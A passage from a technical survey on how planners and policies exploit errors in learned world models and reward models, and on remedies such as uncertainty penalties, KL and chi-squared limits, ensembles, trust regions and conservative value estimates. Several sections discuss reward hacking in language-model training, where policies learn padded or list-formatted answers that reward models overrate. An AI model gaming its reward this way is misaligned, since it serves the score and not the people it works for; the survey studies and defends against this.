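Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a mismatch of 4, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 0.30 and a mismatch of 0.5. A planner that uses only predicted cost picks the failing plan. If σ is 0.2 for the cost and 2 for the mismatch, and β is 1, each unit of mismatch adds 0.1 to a plan's total. The totals are then 0.50 and 0.35, so the planner picks the working plan. This is easier than detection because the penalty only has to rank candidates within one search, by enough to outweigh the failing plan's lower predicted cost. It doesn't need a threshold that separates good plans from bad ones on every problem.

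The next table gives the success rate of the final plan without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate refers to the mean of the planner's distribution, while the success rates refer to a plan sampled from that distribution.

| Task and world model | Planner | Success alone | Success with check | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Wall, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
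| Reacher, LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Cube, LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| PushT, LeWM | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| PushT, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
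| PointMaze, DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. It lowered success for five of the other six, and Tian and colleagues recommend leaving those planners unchanged. An engineer should therefore run the iteration test before adding the check. Where the check helps, it takes little time. For the two models on which the researchers timed it, its small network trained in 4.5 and 15 minutes and added 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. Without the check, tripling the number of candidates raised success on Wall only from 0.39 to 0.45.

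When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The planner may have begun to find plans that satisfy both networks, although the longer search did no harm on Cube. The check's gain on Reacher was small, probably because the effects of joint torques do not simply add up within a block.

A plan can also be consistent with a wrong prediction. In the cup example, a small network trained on the same slow pushes as the world model would recover exactly the planned fast push from the prediction, so the mismatch would be zero, but the cup would still tip over.

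### Three failures in generated video

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) are much more hopeful about warning signals. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recorded runs (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks that range from robot arms to Atari games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten for later. The model's encoder compresses each frame into a latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps, and a decoder turns the result back into an image.

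A hallucination, in their sense, is a predicted video that looks plausible but departs from what the simulator does. They distinguish three kinds, according to the part of the model that fails:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. An unfamiliar maze may come back with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze from the training data.
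- In an action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang count actions as ignored if shuffling them raises the prediction error by less than about 10%.
- In a scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during a longer rollout. In the game Pong, for example, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

They propose one signal for each, none of which needs labels or extra training. The first decodes a predicted state ẑ into an image, encodes that image again, and measures the change:

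u_r = ‖ ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ)) ‖.

The second measures how much the network's estimate x̂ of the clean next state still moves between successive noise-removal steps k, averaged over the second half of the steps:

u_f = average of ‖ x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ ‖.

The third starts N predictions from different random noise and measures their spread around their mean z̄:

u_s = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ ẑᵢ − z̄ ‖².

Fast-moving scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by m, the typical change in the latent state per time step.

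They tested the signals on 9,000 held-out clips of 24 frames. They measured real accuracy by how much closer the predicted video was to the true one than a still copy of the last frame was. This gain is in decibels (dB), where each 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the gain, so higher signals tended to accompany worse rollouts. The signals also identified the tasks on which the model ignored actions (AUROC 0.87 to 0.89) and those on which its rollouts were no better than a still frame (0.92 to 0.94).

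Part of this agreement may come from motion. A still frame is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing by m also raises the signals in slow scenes. The amount of motion alone identified the tasks with poor rollouts at an AUROC of 0.93, almost as well as the signals did. The results also pool 200 tasks, so they may mainly reflect the difference between tasks the model has learned well and tasks it has not.

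Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination to thin coverage of some tasks in the training data. The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26% of the data, and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7%. They therefore continued training while sampling every task with equal probability. This improved the rollouts by 0.88 dB over the original model, compared with 0.42 dB when only the encoder and decoder received the balanced data. Both versions trained for the same number of extra steps, so extra training alone doesn't explain the larger gain from also balancing the prediction network's data.

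For the ten unfamiliar tasks, they had a planner look for action sequences with a high u_r and execute them, in order to collect data where the model was weak. They compared this with other ways of collecting 50 runs per task. After fine-tuning on each set, they used the model for planning, where purely random actions score 0.12:

| Source of new data | Gain over a still frame (dB) | Planning score |
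|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Taking no action | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| Planner seeking high u_r | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| All of these | 4.0 | 0.39 |

Training on the planner's own data brought the planning score to about 90% of what expert or human data achieved. Data from runs in which the agent did nothing improved the predictions by 13 dB but lowered the planning score, presumably because it contains no examples of what actions do. The planning scores come from three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, such as the one on ten familiar tasks between 0.32 with the no-action data and 0.31 with all the data together.

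### Recorded sequences and selected plans

Hansen and Wang found that signals from the model track its real errors, while Tian and colleagues found that scores of this general kind are barely better than chance. The most likely explanation for this apparent disagreement is selection. The 9,000 clips follow recorded actions that no planner chose, whereas CEM chose its plans from thousands of candidates because their predicted futures looked good.

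A strong correlation across all plans can nearly vanish among the selected ones. Suppose that a signal has a correlation ρ with the error over ordinary plans, and that the plans a planner returns have signal values with only a fraction k of the usual spread. If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter, the correlation among the returned plans is

ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²).

With ρ = 0.8, the correlation drops to 0.26 when k is one fifth and to 0.13 when k is one tenth. The planner makes this worse by favouring plans whose cost the model underestimates, so the plans it returns may have larger errors than ordinary plans with the same signal.

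The two studies differ in more than selection. Hansen and Wang compared clips across 200 tasks and measured errors in video, whereas Tian and colleagues compared plans within one task and measured success. Tian and colleagues also did not test u_r, u_f or u_s, two of which require a model that predicts by removing noise. The planning experiments on MMBench2 do not isolate the effect of selection either. Their CEM planner scored 96 candidates per plan, compared with 9,000 in Tian and colleagues' study, and the reported results do not include how well the signals predicted which plans would fail.

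To settle this, one could run CEM on individual MMBench2 tasks for 1, 3, 10, 30 and 60 iterations, calculate the three signals for the plan at each stage, and execute each plan. If the AUROC within each task falls as the search gets longer, selection is the cause. If it stays high, these signals contain information that the scores in the Wall and Cube tests lacked.

Until someone runs it, engineers should set the alarm threshold for optimised plans using executed plans that the planner found with its full search budget, not held-out recordings. A novelty detector is more reliable when it looks at the real starting image, because search can't change that image. In the copied maze described earlier, the distance from the training frames was already very large before planning began. Hansen and Wang's model likewise reconstructed familiar tasks with an accuracy of about 38 dB and unfamiliar ones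 with about 17 dB.

Ensembles face the same problem, because a planner can find plans on which all the members agree and are wrong. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among the released predictor and four retrained ones. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, so the penalty helped, but less than the round-trip check, which reached 0.76. If the retrained predictors used the same faulty positions, they would have tended to make the same mistake. Any signal that an engineer adds to the planner's cost also becomes something that the planner optimises, so the iteration test has to follow the change as well as precede it. ("Extending the range in which the model is reliable" covers retraining the model on plans that fooled it.)

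### Predicted and realised return

For a planner that maximises reward, the most direct measure of exploitation is a plan's predicted return minus the return it achieves over the same steps. If the planner replans after every action, the later steps of each plan are never executed, so at least some plans have to run to the end without replanning. Some gap is normal because of the optimizer's curse, but it is a warning sign if the gap grows as the planner searches more while the achieved return stalls or falls.

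A planner with a small search budget may not exploit its world model. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that takes five action sequences from a trained policy, improves each with a single gradient step, executes the first action of the best one and plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-part pendulum must swing upright, Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between predicted and actual returns over three random seeds with ten episodes each. They suggest that the short prediction horizon and constant replanning kept the planner from exploiting the model. This explanation fits the earlier result that large reversals are impossible within a safe horizon.

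This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a very weak search. In the version built on a world model called Dreamer, the planner looks 15 steps ahead and evaluates the model 75 times per action, whereas a comparable CEM planner needs 120,000 evaluations. The evidence also comes from one task, on which that version averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points, and a low return leaves less room for a large gap. Spieler and Behnke report that more iterations or a longer horizon lowered performance in some environments, possibly because the model was inaccurate.

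Replanning can repair failures without removing their cause. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after ten iterations, before the plans get worse. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and replanning once from where the agent ended up raised this to 88%. An engineer who saw only the 88% would not know that searching three times as long makes a single plan much worse. On Cube, replanning after the full 30 iterations raised success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the round-trip check raised it to 81%.

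### When the planner's objective is wrong

A planner can also fail with an accurate model because its objective rewards the wrong thing. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this by replacing the world model with the simulator itself. Their planner imagined five steps ahead on simulated robot-arm tasks and ranked actions by how close they came to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% of the time when the target was 20 steps away, even though every prediction was perfect. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps, so nearly all of those failures would have occurred even with perfect predictions.

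Short rollouts can miss useful actions because a useful action does not always reduce the distance to the target straight away. A gripper may have to move around an object before it can grasp it, and a five-step rollout may cover only the detour. With five-step rollouts, the learned models ranked an expert's actions reliably above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the prediction network 81 times larger did not extend that range, but rolling out all the way to the target did. For distant goals, planning once with a short rollout succeeded in 23% of episodes, and replanning succeeded in 30%. Rolling out as far as the goal raised success to 47%, and using intermediate targets from an expert's run raised it to 76%. In this case, the benefit of longer rollouts outweighed the added prediction errors.

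Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that a planner far from its goal can lower its cost by moving away. The cost is the distance between latent states, which in the two-room maze rises with real distance at first, levels off at about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120. Of 37 failures on distant goals, 26 ended further from the goal than they had started. The model's predictions were not the cause, since even 75 steps ahead their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

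Singh then changed only the cost and left the model as it was. One replacement decodes positions from the latent states and measures the distance between them. The other is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two states. The table shows the percentage of distant goals reached with two models of the maze, out of 50 attempts each:

| Cost | Extra cost of crossing the wall | Singh's model | Original developers' model |
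|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between latent states | −4% | 26 | 14 |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88 | 70 |
| Estimated number of steps | 24% | 98 | 34 |

The estimated number of steps worked best on the first model, probably because it accounts for the wall between the rooms. On the second model it did much worse than decoded positions. The small network that estimates the steps was trained on real images, and its average error rose from 10 steps to 18 on states predicted by the second model. Training it on predicted states as well reduced that error to 8, but planning success still reached only 34%, possibly because those states came from recorded actions, not from plans that CEM had selected. These results cover a single environment and one random seed per model, but they suggest that the least accurate model in the earlier maze experiments reached the most distant goals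 because its latent distances followed real distances more closely than those of the other two.

Li, Wang and Liu (2026) argue in *Beyond Euclidean Proximity* that the usual measure of distance between latent states can mislead a planner even when those states contain all the information needed for control. Vesessook and Yang studied a different problem in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*: planners that score the last step of a plan but execute only the first part before replanning. They fixed planning on two standard tasks by scoring the end of the executed part instead, without changing the model.

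The true cost from the iteration test helps distinguish errors in the model from errors in the cost function. If a plan's predicted cost is low but its true cost is high, the model was wrong about where the plan would lead. If both are low and the task still fails, the error is in the cost function, and a more accurate model will not help. On Wall, the true cost rose while the predicted cost fell, so the decline in performance there was a case of model exploitation. When both costs stay high, the search may be too weak or the goal too far away. Where a simulator exists, running the same planner with it in place of the model shows how much a better model could improve the success rate.

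## Keeping plans where the model is reliable

When the iteration test shows that a planner exploits its model, an engineer can restrict the planner instead of changing the model. The engineer can penalise uncertainty, keep plans near recorded behaviour, use the lowest score from an ensemble, or base the planner's step size on real results. Each restriction relies on some measure of where the model is accurate, and fails when that measure is wrong.

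### Uncertainty penalties

Much of the work on penalties comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded data without new trials. Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced a method called MOPO in 2020. It trains a policy on imagined rollouts and lowers the reward at every step:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is the world model's estimated uncertainty about the next state, and λ is the penalty weight. MOReL, published the same year by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, ends an imagined rollout with a large negative reward as soon as ensemble disagreement passes a threshold. A MOReL policy therefore learns to avoid uncertain states, whereas a MOPO policy may cross a short stretch of them if it can reach enough reward on the other side.

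The 1,000-plan example shows how large a penalty has to be. The best near plan has a predicted value of 4.5 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 7.9 and 3 for the best far plan. If the planner subtracts k standard deviations from every prediction, the plans score 4.5 − k and 7.9 − 3k, so it switches to the near plan only when k exceeds about 1.7. It still picks the far plan, which is worth 0.8, when k = 1, but picks the near plan, which is worth 2.3, when k = 2.

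The threshold rises as the planner searches more plans. By the same calculation, it is about 0.7 for 100 plans and 2.4 for 10,000. If an engineer tunes the penalty on a small search and then gives the planner more computing time, the planner may exploit the model again.

Too large a penalty also makes the planner reject better plans. Suppose far plans were truly better by 3 on average. The best far plan would then be worth about 3.8, but a planner with k above 3.2 would still choose the near plan.

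If no plan's predicted value is off by more than its penalty, the chosen plan's true value falls short of the best plan's by at most twice the best plan's penalty. The chosen plan's true value is at least its penalised value, which is at least the best plan's penalised value because the planner picks the plan with the highest one. The best plan's penalised value is in turn at least its true value minus twice its penalty. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) gives the version for policies, in which the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's own path. The recorded data therefore have to cover what the best policy does, but not everything else.

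The condition is hard to meet because the penalty has to exceed the error for every state and action. In the cup example, five world models trained on the same slow pushes would all predict that the fast push succeeds. Their disagreement would be almost zero, so no reasonable λ would stop the planner from choosing the fast push. The round-trip check is also a penalty, and it misses the tipped cup too.

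### Staying near the starting policy

A KL penalty needs no estimate of uncertainty. It penalises any departure from the starting policy, whether or not the model is wrong there, on the assumption that the model is accurate for what that policy does. It doesn't help with errors the starting policy already makes often, such as opening the wrong drawer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping the run early.

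KL divergence also barely registers very rare responses. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores, two policies achieved the same large gain with divergences of only 0.15 and 0.0003 nats. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / q(x),

is much more sensitive to responses that the starting policy q almost never gives. It is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so a limit on it would rule out both.

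Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show why this divergence is a natural choice. Take the reward model's score and the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour, and scale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is c, then

score = c × true reward + √(1 − c²) × error,

where the error has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. When the policy moves from q to p, the average error changes by Σ (p(x) − q(x)) × error(x), which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits to √χ². Therefore, for positive c,

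gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in score − √((1 − c²) χ²) ) / c.

The bound requires only that the error and the true reward have finite variance, so the error can depend on the true reward and have heavy tails. For best-of-n sampling, the density n uⁿ⁻¹ gives χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows roughly as n/2, whereas KL divergence grows as log n. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.44 standard deviations for 4 samples and 0.19 for 16, but beyond about 21 samples it no longer rules out a loss. The actual gain may well be larger, since the bound allows for the worst possible error.

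Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring the divergence over the states a policy visits, not only over its choice of action in each state. Suppose a robot steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per step, but after 100 steps the robot is on average 20 steps further right than before, which is two standard deviations of its old position. Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalising divergence over visited states reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty on actions in four realistic settings, including language model training. Estimating which states a policy visits takes more work than comparing action probabilities, and the estimate is least reliable for states the starting policy rarely visits.

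### The lowest score in an ensemble

A planner can also score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 9, 8 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 5. The planner picks the second answer because its lowest score is higher, even though its average is lower. A softer version subtracts a multiple of the spread from the average.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both versions in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model. Both nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. They also reduced it in PPO training, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering the gold reward.

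Neither version helps against errors that all the reward models share. If every member overrates padded answers, a padded answer might score 9, 9 and 8 and win by either rule. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports such errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when only the final training differed, but even with separate pretraining, the policy learned behaviour that every member overrated, such as formatting answers as lists.

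Adding ensemble members therefore helps only to a limited extent. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members cuts the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and no number of members can cut it below 50%.

### Trust regions

Engineers who can afford a few real trials along the way can use them to decide how far the planner may go. A trust region is a limit on how far the next plan may move from the last one that worked. After each trial, the engineer calculates

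ratio = realised improvement / predicted improvement.

A common rule doubles the limit if the ratio is above 0.75, cuts it to a quarter if the ratio is below 0.25, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In the cup example, the fastest recorded push moves the cup 20 centimetres, which leaves it 10 short of the target. Let the first limit be 2 centimetres per second above that speed:

| Push speed (cm/s) | Predicted gap to target (cm) | Real gap (cm) | Ratio | Next limit (cm/s) |
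|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | – | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 6.5 | 3.5/4 = 0.88 | 4 |
| 15 | 0 | 40 (cup tips over) | −33.5/6 = −5.6 | 1 |
| 13 | 4 | 4.6 | 1.9/2 = 0.95 | 2 |

The robot rejects the third push and continues from 12 centimetres per second. Using the trust region, it has found a better push than any in the log, but it tipped one cup in the process. The method relies on the model's accuracy declining gradually. Tipping is abrupt, so the good result at 12 centimetres per second did not indicate that a push at 15 would fail. Where one failure would be unacceptable, the limit should grow more slowly or have a fixed maximum.

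The ratio is also noisy when the result is a success rate. Suppose the model correctly predicts a rise from 60% to 70%. With 50 real trials of each policy, the measured ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.95, and it falls below 0.25 about a fifth of the time. Trust regions therefore suit tasks where each trial gives a precise measurement, such as a distance.

PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. But it does not compare the model's predictions with real results, so many small updates can still take the policy far outside the range of the model's training data.

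### Failure with a perfect world model

If penalties protect against errors in the world model, a better model should improve the results. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. This left no uncertainty, so all the penalties became zero and the various penalty methods became the same algorithm. Its score fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets.

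The cause lies in how these methods handle the distant future. They stop each imagined rollout after a few steps to limit compounding errors, and use a value function Q to estimate the reward that would follow. Training adjusts this function by repeated updates of the form

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The estimate for each state therefore depends on the estimate for the state after it.

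Suppose rollouts start from recorded states and last k steps. States exactly k steps from the nearest recorded state then appear only at the end of a rollout, whatever the policy. The algorithm uses their values to update the values of earlier states but never updates theirs. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. If the value function overrates one, nothing corrects the mistake, and the policy learns to go there. With γ = 0.99 and five-step rollouts, 95% of the overestimate carries back to the starting state.

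Rewards from the original experiments, which used learned world models, support this explanation. On one walking task, the estimated values grew so large that only imagined rewards of around 100 million could have accounted for them. The imagined rewards were all below 10 and no larger than the true ones, so the policy was not exploiting a flaw in the model's rewards. Sims and colleagues also built a small test in which a point moves on a plane. Training with ten-step rollouts failed even though the predictions were perfect. It succeeded when they supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states used in training.

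Their remedy, called RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for the next state in each update. These functions have never trained on edge-of-reach states, so they tend to disagree there, which makes the lowest estimate low. The next table compares RAVL with MOBILE, a leading penalty method. The scores are averages over three datasets for each simulated robot, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

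| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had worked largely by accident. Uncertainty and edge-of-reach states both tend to occur far from the data, so penalising uncertainty also discourages visits to those states. They found that the usual penalties correlate positively with the disagreement among RAVL's value functions.

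These experiments don't show that model errors are harmless. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and that tasks with less accurate models may need both remedies. A CEM planner that counts only the rewards inside its rollout has no edge-of-reach states, but one that adds a learned value at the end can have them. If such a planner does poorly with the true simulator, the value function may be the cause, but the world model could still have faults of its own.

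### Long rollouts without a penalty

Longer rollouts also reduce the influence of the value function, because its estimate after H steps is multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. However, the policy then depends more on the world model's predictions.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) accept that drawback and drop the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 world models and picks one at random for each imagined rollout. The policy has a memory of the rollout so far, so it can learn to adapt to whichever model it is in, and later to the real system. A rollout ends early only when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

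A test with two slot-machine arms shows the intended benefit. The data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. A heavily penalised policy always plays the known arm. The unpenalised policy briefly tries the other and keeps whichever pays more, so it loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's imagined rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened the rollouts by ending them at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recorded data instead of the maximum, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The estimated values in the failed runs were far too high, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

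Even so, NEUBAY did not beat the best pessimistic methods overall:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare NEUBAY only with methods that use a world model. NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor or varied. It was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage.

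Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY. On the 12 locomotion datasets, a small penalty barely changed the average score, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely between tasks. On one dataset for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze, where an ant-like robot navigates a maze, every penalty they tried cut the average score by more than two thirds.

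Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment. This is common practice, including for many of the methods they compare with, but someone who uses offline learning because real trials are scarce can't tune that way.

### The case for keeping some pessimism

Both studies weaken the case for penalising every uncertain prediction, but their methods are still cautious. RAVL is pessimistic because it takes the lowest of several value estimates. Like MOReL, NEUBAY stops a rollout when disagreement is too high, but NEUBAY adds no negative reward. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

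The choice also depends on how serious a failure would be. NEUBAY optimises average performance over all the models that fit the data, while a pessimistic method guards against the worst of them. Trying an unknown bandit arm to learn about it is attractive when a bad result loses one coin, but much less so when the unknown action is pushing a cup hard enough to tip it.

Newer pessimistic methods are designed to be less severe. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), Lin, Wang and Zheng select the k ensemble models that give the lowest values and weight each one in proportion to e^(−value/λ). If three selected models value an action at 10, 8 and 4, the weighted value is 4.7 with λ = 2, close to the lowest, and 7.0 with λ = 20, close to the average of 7.3. An engineer can choose any level of pessimism in between by adjusting λ.

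When the ensemble contains the true dynamics, the theorem from Lin and colleagues still allows an overestimate of the true value of up to λγ log k / (1 − γ), which is about 218 in this example with λ = 2 and γ = 0.99. They describe the result as a strict lower bound, which is stronger than what the theorem proves. The adjustable weighting may work well in practice, but the theorem gives little assurance unless λ is very small.

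### Caution before a second stage of training

A different objection is that caution in one stage of training makes exploitation worse in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model, each with a different value of the penalty weight b. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models and measured its true performance by accuracy on school maths problems.

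Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward model's score and the maths accuracy by their starting values, then measure damage by adding up the amounts by which the score exceeds the accuracy over the run. The damage was 31.1 for b = 0.31, 43.0 for b = 1.00 and 145.8 for b = 2.38. They conclude that more cautious training led to more reward hacking.

The evidence is too weak for this conclusion. Three values fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so the ordering can't reach the significance level the paper reports. The difference was negative for most of each run, so accuracy had held up better than the score relative to their starting values. In the least cautious run, the difference fell to −3 million, probably because a starting value close to zero made the division unstable. The damage measure doesn't count negative differences, however large.

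The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with b, so the comparison changed two things at once. Sahoo and colleagues argue that cautious training narrows the range of responses, and that the reward models then judge those responses less reliably. But the measured randomness of the responses was almost the same in all three versions, and the proof in the appendix shows randomness rising with b, the opposite of the claim in the main text. Responses from the more cautious versions were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

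The study's question is still reasonable, because staying close to the starting policy is not the same as staying close to the reward model's training data, especially when the second stage uses different tasks. A better test would keep the second stage identical, try more values of b with several random seeds, and report accuracy directly.

### Discounting hallucinated success

Penalties need not come from an ensemble. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to predict how far a generated robot video departs from what would really happen. To make its training data, they generate videos from recorded actions and compare them with the recorded frames on objects, depth and motion, along with a score for image quality. The network learns to predict the combined error from the generated frames and the actions alone, so it also works on imagined rollouts that have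 no recorded counterpart. Its hallucination score H runs from 0 to 1 and reduces the reward R for each group of eight frames:

discounted reward = (1 − αH) × R.

Suppose one movement earns a reward of 0.90 with H = 0.5, and another earns 0.80 with H = 0.1. With α = 0.3, the discounted rewards are 0.765 and 0.776, so the more reliable movement scores slightly higher. But the discount can never exceed α, so a completely hallucinated success with a reward of 1 would still earn 0.70, more than an accurately predicted partial success with a reward of 0.65.

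Chen and colleagues trained a robot policy with and without the discount in the same kind of world model, and tested it on three groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Tasks | Before training | Without discount | With discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The clear gain is on the Spatial tasks. On the Goal tasks, the discount slightly lowered success at α = 0.3, but success reached 66.2% at α = 1. The paper describes α inconsistently, as tuned for each group in one place and fixed at 0.3 in another. The figures in the table match 0.3.

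On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials after training with the discount, 29 after training without it, and 27 before training. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

They also tested the detector on 50 clips, of which people had marked 18 as hallucinated. Its AUROC was 0.94 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.99). Using low image quality as the warning sign gave 0.31, worse than chance, so a sharp picture is no evidence of a correct prediction. The test did not include clips from a policy trained against the detector, so people should label some of those too.

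### Setting the penalty weight with few real trials

The best penalty weight differs from task to task. In the NEUBAY experiments, three datasets gained substantially from a penalty, but each needed a different weight. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, argues similarly for a method that penalises disagreement between value functions and uses no world model, but the results support the argument less well. A weight of 1 scored 77.4 on a walking task and 13.7 on a hopping task, but the method did better on both without a penalty, scoring 82.5 and 58.1. Choosing a weight for each task raised the average score over four tasks from 57.7 without a penalty to 59.4, in a comparison that used one random seed.

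A more useful idea in Upadhyay's paper is to scale the uncertainty using held-out data. He measures how badly the value functions fit a held-out part of the log and divides their disagreement by a high quantile of that error. An engineer can do something similar with a world model by taking 99 held-out runs and dividing each run's error in predicted value by its estimated uncertainty. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.3, a penalty of 2.3 times the uncertainty will be at least as large as the error on a new run of the same kind at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

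That weight is only a starting point because, like the calibrated intervals discussed earlier, it covers fewer errors once a planner selects among plans. Splitting the log by policy or site gives a more realistic scale than splitting it at random.

The engineer can then run the planner in the model at several weights, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the starting value, without executing any of the resulting plans. Different weights often produce the same plan. In the 1,000-plan example, every weight above about 1.7 selects the same near plan, so real trials would need to compare only two plans, however many weights the engineer tried.

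Real trials should start with the plan made with the heaviest penalty and move towards lighter ones. A trial counts as a shortfall if the real result is below the prediction minus the penalty. If the penalty covers 90% of errors as intended, the chance of four or more shortfalls in ten independent trials is only about 1%, so seeing four or more would be strong evidence that the penalty's weight is too low. Ten trials without a shortfall are weaker evidence that the weight is high enough, because a penalty that covers only 80% of errors would produce that result about one time in nine.

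An engineer using a reward model with a KL penalty may not need to train a separate policy for each penalty weight. If the penalty acts much like early stopping, the engineer can train once with a light penalty, save policies during the run, and have people compare them. The KL divergence of the policy they prefer is a reasonable first limit for the same planner and reward model. The best-scoring weight or saved policy still needs new trials or new human ratings, because the score that got it selected is likely to be too high (the optimizer's curse).

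## Extending the range in which the model is reliable

Penalties and limits on the planner also rule out plans that would beat anything in the log. To use those plans, engineers have to make the model accurate in more situations. The usual way is a loop:

1. Run the planner in the current model from a set of starting situations.
2. Execute some of the plans it finds and record what happens.
3. Add the new runs to the recorded data and retrain the model.
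4. Validate the retrained model, then run the planner again.

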